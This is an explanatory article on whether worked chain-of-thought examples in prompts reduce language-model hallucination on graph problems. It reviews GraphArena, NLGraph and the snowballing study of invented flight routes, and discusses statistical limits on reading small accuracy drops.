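# Worked examples in prompts as a remedy for hallucination on graph and algorithmic problems, and why adding more can lower accuracy

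## Hallucination on graph problems, and prompts with worked solutions

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text, called the prompt, one short fragment, or token, at a time. Users have known since about 2020 that a model often does better on a problem when the prompt first shows a solved example of a similar problem, called a demonstration. Adding a demonstration does not change the network's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. The model's behaviour changes only because the prompt has changed, and researchers call this in-context learning.

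Researchers now often test worked examples on graph problems, which concern things and the connections between them, partly because a program can check every step of an answer. Worked examples prevent some errors, but models still give routes over connections that do not exist, and adding a third or fourth example sometimes lowers accuracy, the share of answers that are fully correct.

### Correct, feasible and invented paths

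A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. The nodes might stand for airports and the edges for direct flights. A path runs from node to node along edges, and in the simplest case its length is the number of edges it uses. An example problem is to find the shortest path from A to D in a graph with five nodes, A to E, and the edges A–B, B–C, C–D, A–E and E–D.

The correct answer is A–E–D, which uses two edges. A–B–C–D uses three, but every edge in it exists, so it is a feasible answer, meaning one that respects the facts and rules of the problem whether or not it is the best. Now suppose a model answers A–C–D. This answer also has two edges, but the graph has no edge between A and C. A grader that checked only the length would mark A–C–D right and A–B–C–D wrong, even though only the second is a real path from A to D.

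A–C–D is a hallucination, which here means a properly formatted answer that contradicts the facts given in the problem. This usage follows *GraphArena* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that checks the path or set of nodes itself as well as the final number. In one of its examples, Llama 3 8B had to find the largest clique in a network of co-authors, that is, the largest set of nodes that all have edges to one another. The model named four authors, which was the right number, but those four did not form a clique.

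More often, "hallucination" means a false statement about the world. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether any US senator from New Hampshire had studied at the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale, who went to Bowdoin College. A reader needs an outside source to catch that error, and a common remedy is to let the model look facts up. With the five-node graph there is nothing to look up, because the prompt contains every relevant fact, and the answer contradicts those facts only a line or two later.

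Newer models make this kind of error too. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, a 2025 paper, tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, on graph colouring. In this task, the model must give each node one of a few colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. All the models tested, including o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and several stronger successors, sometimes reasoned from edges not listed in the prompt. An invented edge adds a constraint, so a model could declare a colourable graph impossible to colour. Invented edges accounted for the vast majority of some models' wrong answers.

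Some graph problems are much harder than others. Breadth-first search is a simple, exact method for finding the shortest path. To get from A to D, it first lists every node one edge from A, which gives B and E. It then lists every new node one edge from those, which gives C (through B) and D (through E). D appears in the second round, so the shortest path has two edges and runs through E. The work grows roughly in proportion to the number of nodes and edges. Computer scientists call a method fast, or polynomial-time, if its running time on a problem of size *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

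Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding the largest clique, or for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through all the nodes. The yes-or-no versions of these problems, such as "is there a clique of at least four nodes?", are NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, and a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Whether such a method exists is the question of P versus NP, which Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, described as still open on 3 December 2026. On graphs of ten or twenty nodes, a computer can try the possibilities, so benchmark designers still know the right answers.

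The difficulty of these problems does not excuse hallucination, though. Checking that four authors form a clique takes six look-ups in the list of edges. A model that cannot find the largest clique could still name a small one that exists, such as any two nodes joined by an edge.

### The same question in four prompts

The plainest way to put the question is a zero-shot prompt, which contains no demonstrations:

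> A graph has the edges A–B, B–C, C–D, A–E and E–D. What is the shortest path from A to D?

The first sentence is the graph encoding, the way the nodes and edges are written as text. A user could instead list each node's neighbours, or describe the nodes as people and the edges as friendships.

An answer-only demonstration puts another problem in front, with its answer and no working:

> A graph has the edges P–Q, Q–R, R–S and Q–S. What is the shortest path from P to S? The answer is P–Q–S.
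>
> A graph has the edges A–B, B–C, C–D, A–E and E–D. What is the shortest path from A to D?

This shows the model what an answer looks like. It gives no hint of how anyone arrived at P–Q–S. A chain-of-thought demonstration supplies the missing part:

> A graph has the edges P–Q, Q–R, R–S and Q–S. What is the shortest path from P to S? From P, the only edge leads to Q. From Q, edges lead to R and S. S is the goal, so the answer is P–Q–S.
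>
> A graph has the edges A–B, B–C, C–D, A–E and E–D. What is the shortest path from A to D?

The demonstration in effect shows the model how to do a breadth-first search. A model that imitates the pattern will list the neighbours of A, then their neighbours, and will reach D through E before it has to name a path.

A prompt can also get a model to write out its steps without including a worked example. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to otherwise bare questions and found large gains on arithmetic and logic puzzles. This technique, called zero-shot chain of thought, leaves the choice of method to the model. A chain-of-thought demonstration fixes the method in advance, so whoever writes it has to know a good method and write it out correctly.

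### What chain-of-thought demonstrations did in 2022

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) named and popularized the technique. It compared prompts with answer-only demonstrations to the same prompts with a few sentences of working added to each demonstration. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after an answer-only demonstration, but after a chain-of-thought demonstration it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

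The expectation that worked solutions help comes from results on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Eight chain-of-thought demonstrations raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 17.9% to 56.9%, and that of GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9%. Small models got worse. An 8-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, another Google model, fell from 3.2% to 1.6% because it wrote fluent chains of reasoning that made no sense. All these models are now out of date, and reasoning models write out steps without demonstrations.

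Wei and colleagues used worked examples to show PaLM 540B how to join the last letters of two-word names, then tested it on longer names. It got 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names right. With demonstrations that gave only the answers, it failed almost completely on both. The model could therefore apply the procedure to longer names than those in the examples, but its accuracy fell quickly as the names got longer.

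The other concerns how many demonstrations to use. The main experiments used eight, as many as the 1,024-token input allowed. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues varied the number for LaMDA 137B on five datasets, and chain-of-thought demonstrations outperformed answer-only ones throughout. Increasing the answer-only demonstrations from eight to sixteen did not close the gap. This comparison does not show whether adding demonstrations eventually lowers accuracy, because one kind of prompt can stay ahead of the other while its own accuracy rises and then falls (a non-monotonic pattern). None of the datasets contained graph problems.

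Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the wording of a demonstration could matter a great deal. On a coin-flip puzzle where guessing gives 50%, LaMDA 137B scored 99.6% with one author's chains of thought and 71.4% with another's. When the task was to reverse a five-item list, two co-authors failed to write a demonstration that worked at all, but a third wrote one that let a model solve the task perfectly.

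### Why written steps should help: storage

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers for each token they produce. A layer can combine information from many places in the prompt at once, but it needs the result of the layer before it, so the number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another. Tracing a path through a graph consists of such sequential operations. For example, if edges lead from A to B and E, whether D can be reached from A depends on what can be reached from B and E. Writing out intermediate steps avoids this limit because the model reads its own tokens back as input. Once the sentence "From A, edges lead to B and E" is in the text, later passes through the network can start from that result.

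Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how writing intermediate steps changes which problems a transformer can solve. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can handle however long the input. Deciding whether a path leads from one node to another in a directed graph, where edges run one way only, lies outside that class unless standard conjectures in complexity theory are false. Under the same conjectures, a transformer still can't solve the problem if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number of steps grows with the square of the input length, a transformer can run a known algorithm for the problem. If it may grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems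 that have polynomial-time algorithms.

The theorem concerns graphs that grow without limit, and people sometimes stretch it to cover small ones. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows how little it rules out there. In the idealised setting of that paper, a transformer with *d* layers can decide connectivity in a graph of *n* nodes in a single pass as long as

18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ ≤ *d*,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For fifty nodes that comes to thirty layers, and large language models commonly have more. Weights that would solve a benchmark-sized graph without any written steps therefore exist, at least on paper. Whether training finds them is a separate matter. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites near-perfect scores by leading models on small graphs, and also evidence that transformers find the task harder to learn as the graphs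 get larger. For the sizes in most experiments, then, the storage argument gives a reason to expect that steps make the job easier. It does not prove that the job is impossible without them.

Wei and colleagues ran a small test whose results fit the storage idea. They prompted models to write a row of dots before the answer, with as many dots as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. The dots gave the network extra passes but stored no intermediate results. On GSM8K, LaMDA 137B scored 6.4% with dots, 6.5% with answer-only demonstrations and 14.3% with chains of thought. Extra tokens alone did not improve accuracy, though nobody had trained the model to use the dots.

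### Why written steps should help: order

In another variant, Wei and colleagues put the reasoning after the answer. LaMDA scored 6.1%, again no better than with answer-only demonstrations. The model had the same kind of explanation to imitate, but it wrote its own only after giving the answer.

That ordering can do harm, and the clearest evidence comes from the earlier study of senators, which also included a graph test. Each of its 500 questions listed twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another. The flights always formed two separate networks of seven cities, with the starting point in one and the destination in the other, so the correct answer was always no. The prompts included no demonstrations. In an enlarged version published a year later, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-3.5 got 82.0% of the questions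 wrong, GPT-4 88.4% and Llama 2 70B 97.4%.

In one case GPT-4 answered that a route from F to I existed and listed the flights as F to H, H to K, K to G, G to B, and B to I. The prompt included four of those flights but not K to G, the one needed to get from one network to the other. Zhang and colleagues then opened a new session, gave GPT-4 the same list, and asked whether K to G was a valid flight. GPT-4 answered that it was not. In such separate checks, the three models rejected between 94% and 98% of the false claims they had used to support their wrong answers to the flight questions.

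Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. In their tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. The model produces that first word in a single pass through the network, before it has traced any flights, and the word is often wrong. It then continues in the way that best fits the text so far, including that word. After "Yes, there is a series of flights", a coherent continuation needs a route, and if no route exists the model makes one up.

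The correct answer to the flight questions was always "no", so the 88.4% error rate could reflect either a failure to trace flights or a bias towards answering "yes". The follow-up check has the same problem, because the correct verdict was always that the claim was false. A general bias towards "yes" does not fully explain the errors, however, since GPT-4 answered "no" three times out of four in a companion test on prime numbers where the correct answer was always "yes". The errors also persisted after OpenAI updated its models. In a rerun in March 2024, GPT-4 still got 76.2% of the flight questions wrong and GPT-3.5 got 97.0% wrong.

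If the model makes mistakes because it commits to an answer too early, asking for the steps first should help. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the flight questions. They also tried a harder version in which each question asked about three pairs of cities.

| Share of flight questions answered wrongly | Direct question | Zero-shot chain of thought | Zero-shot chain of thought, three pairs |
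|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82.0% | 27.8% | 98.2% |
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 4.2% | 40.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.4% | 87.2% | not tested |

The single sentence removed nearly all of GPT-4's errors but did very little for Llama 2. The remaining errors were mostly of the same kind as before. GPT-4 made 21 mistakes, 20 of which relied on a claim that it rejected when asked separately. The same was true of 123 of GPT-3.5's 139 mistakes. The false claims now appeared in the middle of the reasoning. In one chain, GPT-3.5 wrote that three flights left city E when only two did, then chose the nonexistent flight in its next step. Writing out the steps lets the rest of the answer use earlier results, including false ones.

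*Reliability Scales Inversely*, a study from July 2026, found a similar dependence in long factual answers by Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.28 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the largest, it was 2.85 times as likely. Part of this effect comes from topics on which a model has little information. Looking only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims partly controls for this, and the factors then fell to 1.08 and 1.71.

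The results on the three-pair questions are more worrying. Some increase in errors was inevitable, since each question required three answers, but GPT-4 got 40% of them wrong. If it had handled each pair as well as it handled single questions, and the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 12%. For GPT-3.5, the same calculation gives 62%, and the actual figure was 98.2%. Zhang and colleagues read the outputs and found that the models were again committing early, stating verdicts before working anything out, despite the instruction to think step by step.

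They named chain-of-thought demonstrations as the obvious next step, since a demonstration can show the tracing before the verdict for each pair, whereas an instruction only asks for steps. They did not run that experiment, and they noted that whoever writes the demonstration must know beforehand what kind of reasoning the problem needs. That is easy for shortest paths, since breadth-first search has been in textbooks for decades. It is much less clear what a good worked solution would look like for finding the largest clique in a graph of thirty nodes.

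## GraphArena: none to four demonstrations on two graph tasks

Tang and colleagues tested chain-of-thought demonstrations, which the study of GPT-4 and flights did not include, on two other graph tasks. The test is part of their GraphArena paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Most of the paper measures how often models hallucinate on ten tasks. The demonstration test takes up one paragraph and a row of four small charts, so how much it shows depends heavily on the design of the benchmark.

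### Pieces of real networks

Earlier graph benchmarks mostly used synthetic graphs, such as ones where a program decides at random whether to join each pair of nodes. GraphArena uses pieces of real networks. One network connects 1.35 million computer scientists from the bibliography DBLP, with an edge between any two who have worked together at least five times. Another merges the friendships of about six million users of four social networks. Others come from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, and the flight routes between 3,390 airports. The rest come from a collection of 3.7 million molecules, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges.

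To make a problem from a large network, a program starts at a random node and follows edges at random, occasionally jumping back to the start. The problem's graph consists of the nodes it visits most often and the edges among them. Molecules are small enough to use whole, without sampling.

| Task | Feasible answer | Correct answer | Network | Nodes (small; large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Neighbor | nodes that all have edges to both of two given nodes | all such nodes | co-authors | 4–19; 20–50 |
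| Shortest Distance | a path between two given nodes | one with the fewest edges | DBpedia | 4–19; 20–50 |
| Connected Component | nodes from separate parts of the graph | one node from every part | friendships | 4–14; 15–30 |
| Graph Diameter | a shortest path between some two nodes | the longest such path | DBpedia | 4–14; 15–30 |
| Maximum Clique | nodes that all have edges to one another | the largest such set | co-authors | 4–14; 15–30 |
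| Maximum Independent Set | nodes with no edges among them | the largest such set | friendships | 4–14; 15–30 |
| Minimum Vertex Cover | a set of nodes that touches every edge | the smallest such set | friendships | 4–14; 15–30 |
| Maximum Common Subgraph | a structure found in both of two molecules | the largest such structure | molecules | 4–9; 10–20 |
| Graph Edit Distance | a matching of one molecule's atoms to another's | the one needing the fewest changes | molecules | 4–9; 10–20 |
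| Travelling Salesman | a round trip through every airport | the shortest such trip | flights | 4–9; 10–20 |

The first four tasks have polynomial-time methods and the other six are NP-complete. Each task has 500 small and 500 large problems, which makes 10,000 in all.

Real graphs were harder than synthetic ones of similar size. On small Common Neighbor problems, GPT-4o scored 77.8% with real graphs and 98.6% with random ones. On small Shortest Distance problems, the scores were closer, at 90.4% and 94.6%. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the irregular structure of real networks. Node names may also contribute. One of their sample problems has separate nodes for Manfred Schmidt-Schauss and Manfred Schmidt-Schauß, and a model that merges them will get the edges wrong.

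### How an answer becomes a hallucination

A script first searches the model's response for an answer in the requested format and records the response as missing if it finds none. It then checks whether the answer is feasible and counts it as hallucinatory if it isn't. If the answer is feasible, the script compares it with the optimum, which an exact algorithm has computed in advance, and marks it correct or suboptimal. Feasibility is the share of answers that are correct or suboptimal.

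"Hallucinatory" therefore covers different mistakes in different tasks, which affects how to read the results for the two tasks in the demonstration test. The diameter of a graph is the greatest shortest-path distance between any two of its nodes. The earlier graph with edges A–B, B–C, C–D, A–E and E–D is a ring with a diameter of 2, because no two nodes are more than two edges apart. If a model answers A–B–C–D, every edge in its path exists, but the path fails the feasibility check because A–E–D is shorter. In the Shortest Distance task, the same path from A to D would only be suboptimal. High hallucination rates on Diameter thus include an unknown number of real paths for which the model missed a shortcut.

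Invented edges usually lead to hallucinatory answers, but in the Connected Component task, overlooked edges can. The model must name one person from each component, a part of the graph whose nodes can all reach one another. If it invents an edge between two components, it merges them and names one person too few, and the script marks the answer "suboptimal". If it overlooks a real edge, it may split one component in two and name a person from each half. The script marks that answer hallucinatory because both people belong to the same component.

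A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it fails to give usable answers. On the small polynomial-time tasks, Qwen2.5 72B had the lowest hallucination rate of all ten models, 11.7%, against 13.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Claude gave feasible answers 86.5% of the time and Qwen only 74.8%, because about 13% of Qwen's answers were missing. On the large NP-complete problems, more than a third of Qwen's answers were missing. Tang and colleagues describe missing answers as rare, under 1% in most cases, but their table has enough exceptions to make feasibility the safer measure of improvement.

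### Baseline rates in 2024

The standard prompt defines the task, gives one example problem with its answer, and then lists the nodes and edges of the new problem. Some prompts run to 6,000 tokens. Each model answered each problem once, at a low temperature, which makes its output vary little between attempts. The table gives the results for the best-performing model and the four models later used in the demonstration test.

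| Accuracy / hallucination, % | Polynomial-time, small | Polynomial-time, large | NP-complete, small | NP-complete, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 / 13.4 | 58.7 / 29.5 | 47.8 / 25.5 | 7.2 / 47.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 / 13.4 | 43.5 / 37.3 | 47.3 / 20.2 | 6.3 / 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 51.4 / 35.0 | 24.7 / 61.1 | 33.7 / 24.5 | 3.1 / 58.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.8 / 46.4 | 13.8 / 67.2 | 15.6 / 37.4 | 1.6 / 64.6 |
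| Llama 3 8B | 28.5 / 53.9 | 9.4 / 78.2 | 20.2 / 41.7 | 1.9 / 75.5 |

These rates are out of date, because none of the ten models was a reasoning model and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models Through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of GraphArena's five authors, examines reasoning models.

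Larger graphs produced more hallucinations in every column. On Diameter, GPT-4o's hallucination rate rose from 16% with five nodes to over 80% with thirty. Smaller models also did much worse than larger ones, by a wider gap than on familiar tests. On the small polynomial-time tasks, Llama 3 70B scored 61.2% and the 8B version 28.5%, compared with 93.0% and 79.6% on GSM8K's school math problems.

Computational difficulty affected hallucination less than accuracy. DeepSeek-V2 hallucinated on 35.0% of the small polynomial-time problems but only 24.5% of the small NP-complete ones, probably because some hard problems have feasible answers that are easy to write down. In the Travelling Salesman task, the designers added edges to connect every airport to every other, so any order of the airports makes a legal round trip. GPT-4o gave a feasible trip for 87.0% of the large problems but never the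 shortest one.

The models could do worse than chance on problems where feasible answers took more care. Tang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a program that produces a random feasible answer. On large Maximum Independent Set problems, the random program won 69.2% of the time, presumably because an infeasible answer counts as a loss. A remedy for hallucination would be useful there even if it never helped a model find the optimum.

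### The demonstration test

Tang and colleagues wrote worked solutions by hand for Connected Component and Graph Diameter. They tested DeepSeek-V2, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B with zero to four of these solutions in the prompt, and plotted accuracy and feasibility separately for each task.

Accuracy generally improved with demonstrations. DeepSeek-V2 improved significantly on Component after a single demonstration, but GPT-4o and Mixtral gained only marginally. In some cases performance fell as the number of demonstrations grew. The paper plots the results as curves without a table of values, and its discussion does not identify these cases or give the size of any drop. The discussion also does not cover feasibility separately from accuracy, although feasibility is more closely related to hallucination.

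The appendix prints one demonstration for each task, and neither shows much of the search. The Component demonstration has five people and three friendships: Michelle Nelson with Teresa Hughes, Kevin Brooks with Eric Davis, and Eric Davis with Toni Suarez. The solution repeats the names and friendships, then states that there are two components. It omits the step a model has to get right, which is starting from one person and following the friendships outward.

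The Diameter demonstration has the same weakness. Its graph has five nodes, including France and the film director Vittorio De Sica. The solution states the edges twice, then reports the distances between pairs of nodes without showing how to find them. It covers nine of the ten pairs, leaving out MontereauFaultYonne and SaintFiacre SeineetMarne, two French communes that are also two edges apart. The final answer, a diameter of 2, is still right. A model that copied this approach on a thirty-node graph would have to cover 435 pairs, and it would have learned from the demonstration that skipping one is acceptable.

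The printed Component prompt also repeats its demonstration as the problem to solve, with the same five people and the same three friendships, so a model could answer by copying. This may be a mistake made in preparing the appendix, and nothing else in the paper suggests that the test prompts repeated their own questions. If some did, the reported gains on Component would be too large.

### What "zero" meant

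The standard GraphArena prompt already contains one solved problem, shown with only its answer. Tang and colleagues do not specify whether their zero-demonstration prompt removes this problem, making it zero-shot, or keeps it and counts only worked solutions as demonstrations. A zero-shot prompt is the more natural reading because the charts count demonstrations from zero to four on a single axis.

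The meaning of DeepSeek-V2's gain on Component depends on the baseline. If the baseline was zero-shot, the first demonstration gave the model both the steps and its first example of a finished answer. Component has an unusual answer format, since the model must name exactly one person from each group. A model that listed every member of each group would have identified the groups correctly, but the script would mark its answer as hallucinatory because it contains people from the same component. One demonstration could correct that misunderstanding without improving the model's ability to trace edges. The instructions do ask for one person per component, so it's unclear how often this happened.

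If the baseline was the standard prompt, the model had already seen the format, so more of the gain would be due to the written steps. Testing answer-only demonstrations at each number from one to four would have shown how much. Wei and colleagues made that kind of comparison in 2022, but the GraphArena test did not include it.

### How large a drop has to be

A fall in accuracy after the third or fourth demonstration might also be due to chance. How much accuracy varies by chance depends on the number of problems. Tang and colleagues do not report that number for this test, or whether the graphs were small, large or both. The benchmark has 500 problems of each size per task, so 500 is a reasonable starting assumption.

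Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50%. Its measured accuracy on *n* randomly chosen problems then has a standard error, or typical chance deviation, of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*).

For *n* = 500 this is about 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. To compare two prompts, each tested on its own 500 problems, the two sources of error have to be combined:

√(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 0.032.

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which would happen by chance only one time in twenty. The standard error here is 3.2 points, so the threshold is about 6.2 points, and a fall from 52% to 48% would not be significant.

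Testing both prompts on the same problems reduces the margin of error, because an easy problem is easy with both. The margin then depends on the share of problems, *d*, that a model gets right with one prompt and wrong with the other. If the two accuracies are close, the standard error of the difference is about √(*d*/*n*), where *n* is the number of problems. With *d* at 20% and *n* at 500, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points, so a difference of 3.9 points would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

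| Problems per prompt | Difference needed, separate problems | Difference needed, same problems, *d* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.6 points | 12.4 points |
| 100 | 13.9 points | 8.8 points |
| 500 | 6.2 points | 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 2.8 points |

The researchers had a fixed set of problems, so they probably used the same ones throughout, but a proper calculation requires *d*, which has to be found from the individual answers.

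The paper appears to include an accidental repeat of one test, which gives a sense of how much scores can vary. In a comparison of graph encodings, GPT-4o scored 72.0% on large Shortest Distance problems written as a list of edges, GraphArena's default format. In a comparison of real and synthetic graphs, it scored 68.0% on large Shortest Distance problems from real networks. From their descriptions, both tests used the same model, task and format. The four-point gap may come from a different sample of problems or from a second run. A drop of that size after a fourth demonstration would have been easy to mistake for a real decline.

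The number of comparisons makes this worse. Four models and two tasks give eight accuracy curves, each with three steps after the first demonstration, so there are 24 chances for accuracy to fall. If those later demonstrations had no effect, accuracy would still fall slightly at about half of the steps, and it would fall by more than the threshold at about 24 × 0.025 = 0.6 of them. One would therefore expect a drop "in some cases" even if extra demonstrations were harmless.

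This calculation also doesn't account for the choice of demonstrations. If every three-demonstration prompt used the same three, accuracy could have fallen after the third because three are too many or because the third was a poor one. Wei and colleagues found a gap much larger than six points between demonstrations written by two different people for the coin-flip puzzle. Telling these explanations apart would require testing several sets of demonstrations in several orders, and Tang and colleagues do not mention trying more than one.

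### Whether the results support the conclusion

Tang and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting helps reduce errors but "remains insufficient to resolve hallucinations". The claim about hallucinations is well supported for these models. It requires only that hallucinations remained, whether or not accuracy fell after the third demonstration, and GPT-4o barely improved despite having plenty of room to do so. The claim that prompting reduces errors rests mainly on one model's gain on one task, and the baseline for that gain is uncertain.

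The paper's introduction goes further and describes chain-of-thought prompting as having limited effectiveness on GraphArena as a whole, but the test covered only two of the four polynomial-time tasks and none of the six NP-complete ones. Judging by the printed ones, the demonstrations also state distances and components without deriving them. A solution that traced a breadth-first search node by node would be a stronger remedy, but the experiment didn't test how much it would help. The researchers moved on to fine-tuning, code and repeated attempts instead.

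The experiment is weak evidence that extra demonstrations do harm. Tang and colleagues describe the decline in half a sentence and note that it had also appeared on two earlier benchmarks, NLGraph and GraphQA.

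## NLGraph: when demonstrations helped and when they hurt

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) appear to have been the first to report the pattern on graph problems, in *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?*, using NLGraph, the older of those two benchmarks. They found that demonstrations helped on simple tasks, but that on some harder ones the model did better without them. Their default model was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family that is now several generations old. They also gave 19 problems to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and read the answers one by one.

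The standard version of the benchmark has 5,902 problems. A program makes each graph by joining each pair of nodes with a fixed probability, then adapts it to one of eight tasks.

| Task | What the model must find | Nodes | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | whether a path joins two nodes (yes or no) | 5–35 | 4 |
| Cycle | whether some route returns to its start without reusing an edge (yes or no) | 5–35 | 4 |
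| Topological sort | an order of the nodes in which every one-way edge points forward | 5–35 | 5 |
| Shortest path | the path with the smallest total weight | 5–20 | 5 |
| Maximum flow | the most that can pass from one node to another through edges of limited capacity | 5–20 | 5 |
| Bipartite matching | an assignment of jobs that suits as many applicants as possible | 6–33 | 5 |
| Hamilton path | a path that visits every node exactly once | 5–20 | 5 |
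| Graph neural network | each node's new values after adding up its neighbours' values | 5–15 | 1 |

In the shortest-path task, each edge has a weight, like the length of a road, so the path with the fewest edges is not always the shortest.

### What the written steps added

Wang and colleagues tested answer-only and chain-of-thought demonstrations separately, which makes it possible to see what the steps themselves contributed.

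| Accuracy, % | Zero-shot | Answer-only demonstrations | Chain-of-thought demonstrations | Zero-shot chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity, easy | 83.8 | 93.8 | 94.3 | 79.5 |
| Connectivity, hard | 63.4 | 76.6 | 77.2 | 68.5 |
| Cycle, easy | 50.0 | 80.0 | 84.7 | 55.3 |
| Cycle, medium | 50.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 57.7 |
| Cycle, hard | 50.0 | 61.0 | 53.3 | 49.0 |
| Shortest path, easy | 29.4 | 31.1 | 63.9 | 8.9 |
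| Shortest path, hard | 21.0 | 26.0 | 29.5 | 7.5 |
| Graph neural network | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.0 | 0.0 |

On easy shortest-path problems, the steps raised accuracy from 31.1% to 63.9%, or 59 more correct answers out of 180. On hard ones, accuracy rose from 26.0% to 29.5%, which is seven more out of 200 and could easily be chance. The benchmark also gives partial credit. A real path scores 1/*r* if it is the *r*-th shortest, and an invented one scores zero. On the hard problems, partial credit was 35.7% without the steps and 35.8% with them.

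The method in the demonstrations may be partly to blame. The prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also included chain-of-thought demonstrations, and all the shortest-path answers printed in the paper begin by listing "all the paths" between the two nodes, then pick the one with the smallest total. That works only if the list is complete. One of the printed problems has seven nodes and 19 edges, which allow more than 200 paths from node 2 to node 3. GPT-4 listed 18 and named three with a total weight of 5 as the shortest, but it missed 2–0–5–3, whose total is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Dijkstra's algorithm, the textbook method for weighted graphs, avoids listing every path by finding the distance to the nearest node first, then the next nearest, and so on until it reaches the goal. A demonstration of that method might have carried over better to large graphs, but it would have been longer and harder to imitate.

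The steps helped most clearly with the graph neural network task, which requires no search. In this version of a graph neural network, each node starts with two numbers and replaces them with the sums of its neighbours' numbers. Replacing a single answer-only demonstration with a single chain-of-thought demonstration raised the share of graphs that text-davinci-003 got entirely right from 0% to 31%, and the share of nodes with correct values from 20% to 65%.

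Even here the written steps could mislead a model. In one printed problem, node 5 has two neighbours with starting values [1,1] and [0,1], so its new value should be their sum, [1,2]. By the time GPT-3.5 reached node 5, it had already written down the neighbours' new values, [0,2] and [1,2]. It added those instead of the starting values and got [1,4].

Cycle detection is the only task in the table where adding the steps clearly hurt accuracy. Half of the graphs contain a cycle, and the zero-shot prompt scored 50.0% at every level, which is what a model would score if it gave the same answer every time. Answer-only demonstrations raised this to 80% on easy graphs, 70% on medium and 61% on hard. Adding the steps produced seven more correct answers on the 150 easy graphs but lowered accuracy by 6.7 points on the medium graphs and 7.8 on the hard ones. The paper's average for the task fell from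 70.3% to 66.8%, although the three printed scores with steps average 67.1%. With 600 medium and 400 hard problems, both losses are probably too large to be due to chance.

NLGraph prints a clear example of hallucination on the cycle task. The graph has eight nodes and the edges 2–4, 0–3, 1–2, 5–7, 1–5, 6–5 and 1–0, and it has no cycle. GPT-3.5 reported a cycle that used the edges 4–0 and 3–1, neither of which exists. GPT-4 used only real edges, 1–0, 1–2 and 2–4, but it called them a cycle when they form a simple path from 0 to 4. The prompts for both models included correct solutions to other cycle problems.

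Wang and colleagues wrote chain-of-thought solutions for medium and hard cycle problems and used them as demonstrations in place of easier ones. Accuracy dropped as the demonstrations got harder. Solutions for bigger graphs are also longer, so the test can't separate the effects of difficulty and length.

On easy shortest-path problems, zero-shot chain of thought scored 8.9% for accuracy and 62.4% for partial credit, which doesn't fit the stated definitions. A correct path earns full credit and any other path at most half, so 8.9% accuracy allows partial credit of at most 8.9 + 91.1/2 ≈ 54.4%. Some correct paths must have been marked wrong for another reason, perhaps because the model left out the total weight, which the task also asked for. On hard problems, this prompt earned 44.0% partial credit, more than any other prompt in the table. Its low accuracy is therefore poor evidence that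 text-davinci-003 needed demonstrations to find paths, though it may have needed them to report paths in the right form.

### The tasks where demonstrations lost

On topological sort and maximum flow, answer-only demonstrations generally beat chain-of-thought ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model did not learn to write correct intermediate steps for these problems. GPT-3.5 failed in a different way on one six-node sorting problem. It correctly wrote that node 2 could come only after nodes 4 and 5, but in the same paragraph it gave the final order as 3, 4, 0, 2, 1, 5, which puts node 2 before node 5.

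Partial credit on a hard flow problem depends only on the size of the claimed flow, so a low guess earns credit whether or not the model has a workable plan. Demonstrations with worked steps scored 22.1%, against 12.4% for answer-only demonstrations. When Wang and colleagues sampled five chains of thought per problem and took the most common answer, a technique called self-consistency, partial credit fell to 8.6%. They attribute the 22.1% to something close to guessing.

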